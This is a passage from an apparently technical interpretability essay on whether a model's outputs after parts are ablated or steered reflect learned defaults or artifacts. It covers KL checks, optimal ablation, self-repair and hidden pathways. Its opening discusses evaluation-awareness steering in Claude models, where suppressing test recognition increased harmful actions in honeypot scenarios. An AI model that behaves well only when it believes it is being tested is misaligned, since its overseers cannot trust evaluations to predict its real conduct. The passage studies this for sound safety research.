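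Side effects could bias the result the other way. A feature for fake or suspicious content probably helps Claude recognise fraud as well as tests, so suppressing it could make the model easier to misuse than it is with real users, when the feature works normally. This would explain why cooperation with misuse rises so consistently. Mythos Preview's vector for behaving differently when observed has a similar problem, because it contrasts how an agent behaves as well as what the agent believes. Anthropic acknowledges that its Sonnet 4.5 vectors might mix evaluation awareness with alignment, though the prompts used to derive them don't mention good or bad behaviour. Researchers could check for side effects directly by suppressing the same vectors in ordinary conversations that the model doesn't take for tests, where any change in behaviour would be a side effect.

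The resemblance to real use is the hardest premise to defend. Subtracting the same amount at every token can overshoot wherever the signal is weak. Subtracting "fictional minus real" also adds "real", so it is closer to spoofing the signal than deleting it. The spoofing might be useful, since the situation would be real after release. But the scenario keeps its contrived details, such as the conveniently timed maintenance window, and the model has to process them together with a signal that nothing is staged, a combination that rarely occurs in real use. These honeypots also lack the natural comparison that the maze experiment had.

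*Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently in evaluations. Because the researchers choose the difference, they know how the model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested, and they can check whether suppression reproduces that behaviour. Even if it does, the method might not work on awareness that develops by itself during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies steering to six open models, using vectors built from prompts that announce either a real user or an AI evaluator. These announcements are much more explicit than the details that give away a honeypot, so the resulting vectors may represent something different.

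The experiments therefore support the claim that recognising a test contributed to Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in some scenarios. They can't be used to estimate how often it would misbehave in real use, because the estimate could be too high or too low.

### Deception features and claims of experience

A similar inference appears in a more disputed setting. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) changed features related to deception and roleplay in Llama 3.3 70B. They first told the model to focus on its own focus and continually feed its output back into its input, then asked it to answer honestly, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?"

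Each trial changed two to four features together. The model said it was conscious in 96 percent of 50 trials when the features were suppressed and in 16 percent when they were amplified. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the model answered truthfully 44 percent of the time with suppression and 20 percent with amplification.

Berg and colleagues argue that if claims of consciousness were roleplay, amplifying the features for roleplay and deception should produce more such claims. Since it produced fewer, they suggest that the models may be roleplaying when they *deny* having experiences. They conclude only that the features may affect honesty in general, including honesty about the model's own states, not that the models are conscious.

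Alternatively, the model may be imitating human text. People who write about their attention in the first person describe experiences, and almost anyone who is asked whether they are conscious says yes. The model could continue in that style without representing it as roleplay, in which case its claims of experience wouldn't depend on roleplay features. Berg and colleagues accept that this is possible, and cite earlier work in which a 52-billion-parameter base model consistently agreed with the statement "I have phenomenal consciousness". On this account, the claims are a partial-information prior, a likely continuation of the prompt.

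Another explanation is that suppression weakens a trained denial. Many developers finetune their models to say they aren't conscious, and removing that response could expose an older one, as suppressing Claude's refusal exposed a guess about chess. Training seems to affect such answers in other models too. Anthropic found that in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the feature that had fallen most on questions about the model's opinions was one for AI self-reflection.

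Berg and colleagues offer two results against this explanation. Suppressing the features produced no claims of experience after control prompts, including one that asked the final question directly. It also had little effect on responses about violence, sex and other subjects that models learn to avoid. The control prompts are the stronger evidence, because a denial that depended only on these features should have disappeared there too. But the self-referential prompt may weaken the denial before suppression begins. Without any change to their features, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several Claude models claimed experience in every trial with that prompt. The result for violence and sex is less relevant, since a model can learn to deny consciousness separately from its other refusals.

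General disruption is a weaker explanation, because although a damaged model might say yes to almost any question, it should then also have claimed experience after the control prompts. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the 96 and 16 percent figures come from opposite interventions. If the unaltered Llama says yes to most such questions after the self-referential prompt, most of the gap comes from amplification, and we learn very little from suppression.

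Giving the same prompt and question to Llama's base model would help separate these explanations. If the base model claimed experience just as often, the claims would probably come from human text and the denials from chat training. It would be harder to show that the claims are true. Even if the features track honesty, an honest answer can be mistaken, and with the features suppressed the model still failed to give truthful answers to more than half of the TruthfulQA questions.

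## How to tell a learned default from an artifact

Most of the cases so far lack at least one experiment that would help settle what the fallback output means:

| What researchers removed | Fallback output | Best-supported reading | Most useful further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar content, in image classifiers | Label frequencies | Base-rate prior | Retraining with different label frequencies |
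| Squares of a photograph | "Crossword puzzle", "maze" | Artifact of the mask | Length of the internal vectors |
| All but the outlier dimensions in pythia-12b | "the", "a" | Rough base-rate prior | Divergence from the unigram distribution |
| Super weights | More stopwords | Mainly an artifact in four models, undecided in Llama-7B | Average prediction on ordinary text |
| Random weights in one layer | Loops, stock phrases | Undecided | Probabilities before the loop starts |
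| Mathematics heads | Unreported wrong answers | Undecided | Distribution of the wrong answers |
| Small pieces of a late feed-forward matrix in GPT-J | Facts instead of common words | Loss of a partial-information prior | Scoring that accepts longer answers |
| Token-copying heads | Paraphrase | Partial-information prior | Intact model's wording when given only the meaning |
| Retrieval heads | Remembered or invented answers | Partial-information prior if remembered, undecided if invented | Separate counts of each kind of answer |
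| Claude's recognition of a subject | Apology or refusal | Probably a trained default | Both groups of name features set to zero |
| The maze agent's cheese signal | Top-right corner | Trained default | Training with the cheese near another corner |
| Recognition of a test | Some harmful actions | Undecided | The same suppression in ordinary conversations |
| Deception and roleplay features | Claims of experience | Undecided | The same prompt in the base model |

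The case that a fallback is a learned default is strongest when researchers could predict it in advance, as they could for the label frequencies and the maze agent's corner.

### Agreement with a separately measured prior

Suppose the correct answers to a four-choice test have base rates of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and two different knockouts produce these average outputs:

| | A | B | C | D | KL divergence from the base rates |
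|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First knockout | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Second knockout | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.37 |

A is the most likely answer after either knockout, so a researcher who recorded only the top answer could conclude that both had exposed the base rates. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence separates them. For an output q and base rates p, it is

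KL(q‖p) = Σ q(a) × ln(q(a) / p(a))

The formula uses natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat. Swapping q and p gives 0.53 for the second knockout, which is the extra loss per question compared with answering from the base rates.

Researchers who sample answers instead of reading the probabilities need to allow for chance. With 100 sampled answers, even a model that matches these base rates exactly will show an average divergence of about 0.015. A measured divergence of 0.02 would therefore be no evidence against a match, while 0.37 would be strong evidence against one.

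The average output also matches the base rates perfectly if the model answers every question correctly and with certainty, so researchers need to measure the divergence on each question separately. If q_x is the output on question x and q̄ is the average output, then

average of KL(q_x‖p) = KL(q̄‖p) + average of KL(q_x‖q̄)

The last term is the mutual information between question and answer. For the perfect model, the first term on the right is 0 and the second is 1.14 nats. A model that has really fallen back on the base rates scores close to 0 on both.

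The benchmark should match the information that remains after the knockout. A unigram model's perplexity is suitable if nothing remains, and a content-free prompt is better if the model still has access to the format. Researchers should choose the benchmark before they look at the fallback output, because with enough candidate priors, one will probably fit.

A mismatch doesn't prove that the output is an artifact. In the first section's example with answers A and B, mean ablation gave A a probability of 0.91, above its base rate of 0.745, although nothing in the model had become incoherent.

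### Stability across replacement values

A learned fallback should appear no matter which uninformative vector replaces the missing one. An artifact is more likely to depend on the choice of vector, because different replacements insert different misleading information. However, a disruptive replacement can hide a learned fallback that a less disruptive one would reveal.

Li and Janson designed optimal ablation to find the gentlest constant. In the notation of the first section, that constant is

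a* = the a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

where X is a random input from the task, M(X, a) and M(X) are the damaged and intact models' outputs, and L measures how far apart they are. No formula gives a* directly, so Li and Janson start from the part's average vector and improve it by gradient descent.

No replacement that ignores the input has a lower expected loss than optimal ablation, which inserts the best constant. Zero and mean ablation also insert a single constant, so they can't do better. Resample ablation inserts a random one, so its expected loss is an average over many constants, which can't be lower than the loss from the best one. All these methods delete the same information about the input, so any loss beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing, the insertion of misleading information.

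Li and Janson measured this excess for each attention head and feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small on the name test. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1 percent of the loss from zero ablation, 17.7 percent of that from resample ablation and 33.0 percent of that from mean ablation. Optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing entirely, since any constant may carry some information for the later layers.

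Optimal ablation measures how much a part matters well, but it is a poor test of whether a model stores a prior. In the example with answers A and B, the best constant gives A a probability of 0.745, the base rate, whether or not the model is biased. The search settles on a logit difference of 1.07 if the model has no bias, and on −1.23 if it has a bias of 2.30 towards A, to cancel the excess. The output matches the base rate because the researcher optimised the replacement to make good predictions, so the match isn't evidence that the model had stored the base rate.

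Simpler replacements don't have this problem, but none of them always does the least damage. Setting massive activations to zero ruined the performance of a language model, while setting them to their averages did no harm. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found the reverse in convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 pictures. As they removed more feature maps, the grids of numbers that each filter produces, zeros did significantly less damage than averages. This is probably because the networks used ReLU units, which output zero whenever their feature is absent. Zero was therefore a normal value in training, while an average over many pictures might not match any real picture.

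### Random controls and gradual damage

A matched random control shows whether a fallback depends on which parts are removed or only on how much is removed, but it can't rule out an artifact. Removing 7,000 other large weights did little harm to Llama-7B, so the effect of removing the super weight was specific to that weight. In several other models, though, the stopwords were still mainly an artifact.

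Removing the same number of random parts is a weak control when the targeted parts are much more important than average. The random knockout may leave the model almost intact, so its output is little evidence of how the model behaves when badly damaged. A researcher could instead keep removing random parts until the loss equals that of the targeted knockout, and then compare the outputs. If both models write "the", the word is probably a general response to damage.

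Removing units gradually gives more information than a single knockout. Morcos and colleagues removed units from image classifiers in ten random orders and plotted accuracy against the number removed. The curves must end at chance, because a network with no units left can't use the image. Networks that had memorised randomly assigned labels lost accuracy sooner than those that had learned real ones. Plotting the distribution of answers in the same way would show whether it moves towards a prior as information disappears or suddenly jumps to something else.

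It matters how the researcher reduces the signal, because shrinking a vector towards zero doesn't necessarily shrink the information it carries. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a way to measure this. They asked models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact they asserted. For any replacement value v, they define the dose

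λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the part's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the one in the prompt. A dose of 1 leaves the part unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 inserts the value from the other statement.

Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one. Replacing the value with 5 gives a dose of 0 for both, but replacing it with 0 gives a dose of −5 for the true statement and +5 for the false one. A value of 0 is far below 4, the neuron's normal value on the false statement. The model might then answer "False" to everything, which would look like a default even though the knockout had inserted strong evidence for that answer.

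Mean ablation has a milder version of the problem. Its average dose is 0 if the reference collection contains equal numbers of true and false statements, but individual pairs have different midpoints. When a pair's two values are close together, even a small mismatch is a large dose. Ahmad and colleagues found doses with magnitudes as large as 5.1.

Moving the neuron's value gradually from 6 to 5 would be safer than deleting it in one step. If the output approaches a prior as the dose approaches 0, that is consistent with a loss of information. An output that appears only at doses beyond −1 is harder to attribute to missing information, because the neuron has gone past its value on the opposite statement.

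### Compensation by later parts

Later parts of a model often offset some of the damage from a knockout, which researchers call self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed factual statements. They first measured each attention layer's direct effect, which is how much its output adds to the logit of the model's top token. They then replaced that output with outputs from other prompts.

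Knocking out a layer should lower the logit by at least that layer's direct effect, since later layers may also depend on its output. For most layers, the logit fell by less. In the examples, a later attention layer contributed more than before, and late feed-forward layers that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so exposure to missing parts during training can't explain the result.

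Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single attention heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes self-repair exceeded the head's original effect, and the prediction improved.

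Part of self-repair is a side effect of the final rescaling step. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so rescaling magnifies whatever remains. For one head in Pythia-160M, this happened on 91 percent of the tokens where the head mattered most under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30 percent of self-repair, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

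Rescaling can also make a fallback output look more confident than the remaining evidence justifies. If a damaged model's logits favour A over B by 2, A has a probability of 0.88. Multiplying the logits by 1.2 raises it to 0.92 without adding any information. Researchers can prevent this by keeping the scale from the intact run, as Rushing and Nanda suggest, or reduce it by avoiding zero ablation.

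Another part comes from neurons that normally counteract the missing head. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Removing the head also removes that subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. Attention heads can have the same effect. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that two later heads that normally suppress copied names accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair after researchers removed the heads that copy the correct name in GPT-2 small's name test.

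Ahmad and colleagues argue that this opposition is present all along and that a knockout only reveals it. In four instruction-tuned models, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the evidence for the true-or-false answer. They changed those neurons' signal in steps and measured how much each of 81 later components supported the correct answer. For 68 of them, the support reliably followed a straight line:

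support = constant + γ × λ

A component with a negative γ works against the main neurons, so its support rises as their signal falls. Of the 68 components, 52 behaved this way. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at the doses in between fairly well. A component that switched on only when the signal disappeared would have produced a bend.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right, compensation is often an ordinary learned response to a weaker signal, and finding it doesn't make a fallback output an artifact. But most of their evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer. They also say their results don't rule out parts that become active only after a knockout.

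Because of self-repair, a damaged model may give its normal answer even if the missing part mattered a great deal. If it gives a different answer, that answer reflects both the information that remains and the adjusted behaviour of the later parts. Gregory described the same complication in radios.

### Restoring the signal

Putting back the entire vector that a knockout removed always recovers the intact model, so it proves nothing. Restoration is informative when researchers put back only the signal they think was important. When they restored only the super activation in Llama-7B, most of the damage remained, so the proposed explanation was incomplete.

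Researchers can also start from an input that naturally lacks the information. Miller and colleagues distinguish destroying a signal during a normal run from inserting it into a run on an altered input. For retrieval heads, the altered input could be a question without its document. The intact model's answer to that question predicts what the knockout should produce. Inserting the heads' normal outputs should then restore the document-based answer. If it does, those outputs carry enough information to change the answer, but this doesn't show that they are the only route, because the inserted signal can spread through the rest of the model.

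The first half of this design, finding ordinary inputs on which the signal is already absent, is the closest thing to direct evidence for a learned fallback. The maze agent behaved much the same way when researchers subtracted the cheese signal as when they hid the cheese. Undamaged language models invented answers when their retrieval heads were inactive. There is similar evidence for self-repair. Rushing and Nanda note that the backup heads that take over when the main heads are missing in GPT-2 small's name test sometimes copy names in ordinary text with nothing removed.

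Some signals, such as the super activation, are never absent in normal use, so there is no natural case to compare with the knockout. Even where a comparison is possible, similar outputs can come from different internal processes.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, examined when an unnatural internal state undermines a conclusion. They tested three common ways of changing a model's internal vectors, and all three produced states outside the natural distribution. They call such a departure a divergence and argue that it is sometimes harmless. If a weight matrix W ignores a direction v, so that Wv = 0, then

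W(h + v) = Wh

and adding v to the state h changes nothing that W computes. A state can therefore be very unusual without affecting the output.

A divergence is pernicious when it undermines the claim that an experiment is supposed to support. One way this happens is by activating a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that assigns class A whenever the sum of three units is positive. For an input h with four numbers, the third unit computes

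max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural inputs for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The network's third unit is zero on all four. Suppose a researcher turns the first B input into an A by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The first two units stay at zero and the third rises to 0.5, so the network outputs A. The total score equals that of a natural A input, but it comes entirely from a unit the network never uses for natural inputs.

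A deletion can activate the same unit. The third number is 1 on every input, so mean ablation would leave it unchanged. Setting it to zero turns the first A input into (1, 0, 0, 0), which raises the third unit from 0 to 1 and the total score from 0.25 to 1.25. The extra score comes from a unit that is inactive on every natural input, but a researcher might take it as evidence that the third number normally suppresses a strong preference for A.

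Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what the researcher claims. If the claim is only that adding a vector can change the answer, it doesn't matter which pathway produces the change. Reading a fallback output as a learned default is a stronger claim, because it assumes that the damaged model is using processes that training shaped.

They also describe dormant changes, which have no visible effect in one context but alter the answer in another. When they added context to the small network, the same modified state still gave A in some contexts but switched to a third class in others. In some of those, the context alone would not have caused the switch. Testing a fallback on many kinds of prompt reduces the risk of missing a dormant change, though nobody can test every context.

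### Planted pathways and a test downstream

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which changes work through hidden pathways. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting such pathways themselves. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and each modified version contained 24 added units of the form

activity = max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the input to a feed-forward layer and u is a chosen direction. They set the threshold b slightly above the highest value of u · x on any test prompt. The units were therefore silent on all the test prompts and left the model's answers unchanged, but a change to the internal state could activate them.

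The prompts tested verb agreement ("The keys near the cabinet", followed by "are") and pronouns ("The king from Paris said that", followed by "he"). Liu and Chen changed the models' internal states to make them give the opposite answer, for example by inserting a vector from another prompt or adding an average difference. After each change, they switched the planted pathways off. If the intended answer disappeared, the change had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They made about 1.4 million such changes.

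Measuring how far the changed state is from natural ones detected these cases poorly in Liu and Chen's tests. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. The two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and no higher than 0.62 on either task. States that worked through planted pathways were often closer to natural states than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the state can trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own process often takes a larger one.

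A common safeguard is to choose a replacement that keeps the model close to its usual states. This makes some kinds of incoherence less likely, but closeness alone doesn't show that the output is a learned default.

Their alternative, the Hidden-Pathway Contribution, examines what happens in the later layers. They record the range of each later feed-forward neuron during natural runs that end in the same answer. They then repeat the changed run while forcing every neuron to stay within its range, and measure how much of the decision disappears:

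HPC = max(0, lost margin) / typical natural margin

The margin is the difference between the logits of the two answers. Suppose a changed model has a margin of 4 in favour of "she", restricting the neurons reduces it to 1, and a typical natural margin is 3. HPC is then (4 − 1) / 3 = 1, which means the unusual activity contributed as much as a typical natural margin.

This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model when planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. It did much worse when Liu and Chen designed the pathways so that every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unnatural. In the three larger models, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70. First moving the later activity towards the most similar natural examples raised the score to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most of these tests, but it stayed at 0.48 for pronouns in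 Qwen2.5-7B. For GPT-2 small, the score on pronouns was 0.57. Liu and Chen regard these in-range pathways as an unsolved problem.

Liu and Chen also applied the test to models without planted pathways. For standard interventions, at most 0.8 percent of successes depended on out-of-range activity for more than a typical margin. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where they used gradient descent to find an effective change while forbidding the directions most likely to carry the real signal. In some versions of that experiment, about 30 percent of the successes on verb agreement failed the test. These results can't rule out in-range pathways, because the same threshold caught at most 2.6 percent of the ones they had planted.

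Searching for an effective change can find one that works through an abnormal pathway. On the pronoun task, when gradient descent could use planted pathways that were visible in individual neurons, 81 to 100 percent of its successes relied mostly on them. Optimal ablation also uses gradient descent to choose a vector. It has a different goal and must use one constant for every input, which may limit the problem, but a low loss doesn't prove that the later layers are working normally.

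Grant and colleagues, like Liu and Chen, mostly studied states that researchers had swapped or steered to produce a chosen answer, so applying their conclusions to deletions is an inference. The small network shows that a deletion can activate a hidden pathway, but nobody has measured how often this causes the fallback outputs of real language models.

The Hidden-Pathway Contribution could be adapted to tell a learned default from an artifact. If a damaged model answers "the", researchers could record the neurons' ranges on ordinary prompts where the intact model also answers "the", then restrict the damaged model to those ranges. If "the" disappeared, the fallback would depend on activity that doesn't normally accompany that answer. Self-repair could distort the result, since restricting some neurons may cause later ones to compensate. The current test also covers only feed-forward neurons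 at the final position, so it would miss pathways that run through attention, including the super weight's.
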